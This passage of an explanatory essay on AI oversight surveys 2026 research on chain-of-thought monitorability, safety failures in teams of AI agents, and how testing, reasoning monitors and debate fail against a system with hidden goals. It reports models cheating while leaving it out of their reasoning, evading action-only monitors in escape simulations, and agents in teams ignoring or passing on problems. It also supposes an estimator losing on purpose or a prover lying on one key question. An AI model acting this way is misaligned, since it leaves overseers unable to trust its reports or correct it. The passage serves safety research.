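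A chain of thought also doesn't contain everything a model computes. Leela's network, for example, looks several moves ahead without writing anything down. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied how much models can work out without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models that predict text better after their first stage of training do more unwritten reasoning, and some changes to their architecture also increase it. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can give models more control over their written reasoning. Both measures are imperfect guides to monitorability, but together they suggest that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through what they write. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects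 further evidence of the link between predicting text and unwritten reasoning.

AISI used mathematics problems to measure how well models reason without writing their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests don't show how often models do this without instructions. In simulations that told models to escape a restricted environment, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some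 of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

The outlook for monitoring was better earlier in 2026. OpenAI reported in March that models had trouble controlling their written reasoning, and had more trouble after more post-training. In May, Jordan Taylor of AISI gave a personal view that AI systems that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught, for example through their reasoning or because they admit it. But in AISI tests described in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, models often left cheating out of their written reasoning, and when asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

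Training may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. This resembles the bonus Saunders discussed, but it doesn't use a monitor's rating, so it doesn't reward the model for satisfying a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and there were also gains in models they hadn't altered this way.

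### Teams of AI agents

AI agents also delegate to one another. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams of Claude agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams acted less safely than single agents running the same models. One cause appears to be diffusion of responsibility, which also occurs in groups of people when everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

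Adding agents can make a team less careful. Suppose an agent working alone checks for a danger 90% of the time, but each member of a team of five checks 30% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one checks is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

Putting one agent in charge of safety reliably helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the whole team. Giving the agents a group chat or having them criticize one another's work didn't reliably help, perhaps because these gave agents more chances to raise a problem without making any agent responsible for doing so. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

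This supports the escape claim for teams, since agents working together often did not make checks that single agents made. Much of the problem here comes from unclear responsibility, whereas in Taylor's tree of subagents such failures would come from errors that corrupt goals as agents pass them down.

### If the system works against its overseer

Suppose a tester gives a system 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and finds no failures. If the system fails at the same rate in tests and in use, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. This bound is useful for a system that makes honest mistakes, as long as the tasks are like those it will get in use. But random testing can't support the bound if the conflict claim is true of a system that can tell tests from real use.

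Reading a model's reasoning has a different weakness, which is that it misses whatever the model doesn't write down. Unwritten reasoning can contain an honest mistake as easily as a plan against the overseer, so it matters even if the conflict claim is false. The model's control over what it writes matters mostly if it has a reason to hide something. Putting one agent in charge of safety would also fail if all the agents were copies of a model whose goal conflicted with the users' goal, since the agent in charge would have the conflicting goal too.

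If the specification is complete and the checker is sound, a machine-checked proof can be trusted regardless of the motives of whatever found it, so relying on one requires only that the delegation claim be true. Limits on what a system can do also don't depend on its motives, as long as the limits hold. The taxi's navigation subtask can't drop a passenger in the wrong place, but an AI agent that can write and run programs is much harder to confine.

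Prover-estimator debate depends partly on the conflict claim being false. Its guarantee covers any prover, even a hostile one, but only if the estimator tries to win. If the two are copies of a model with a hidden goal, the estimator might advance that goal by losing on purpose. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a prover could answer honestly almost every time and lie on the one question that mattered for its goal.

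Overseers who don't know whether a system has goals of its own can still use tests and written reasoning for work they can correct later. For actions they can't undo, they have more reason to insist on proofs and firm limits.
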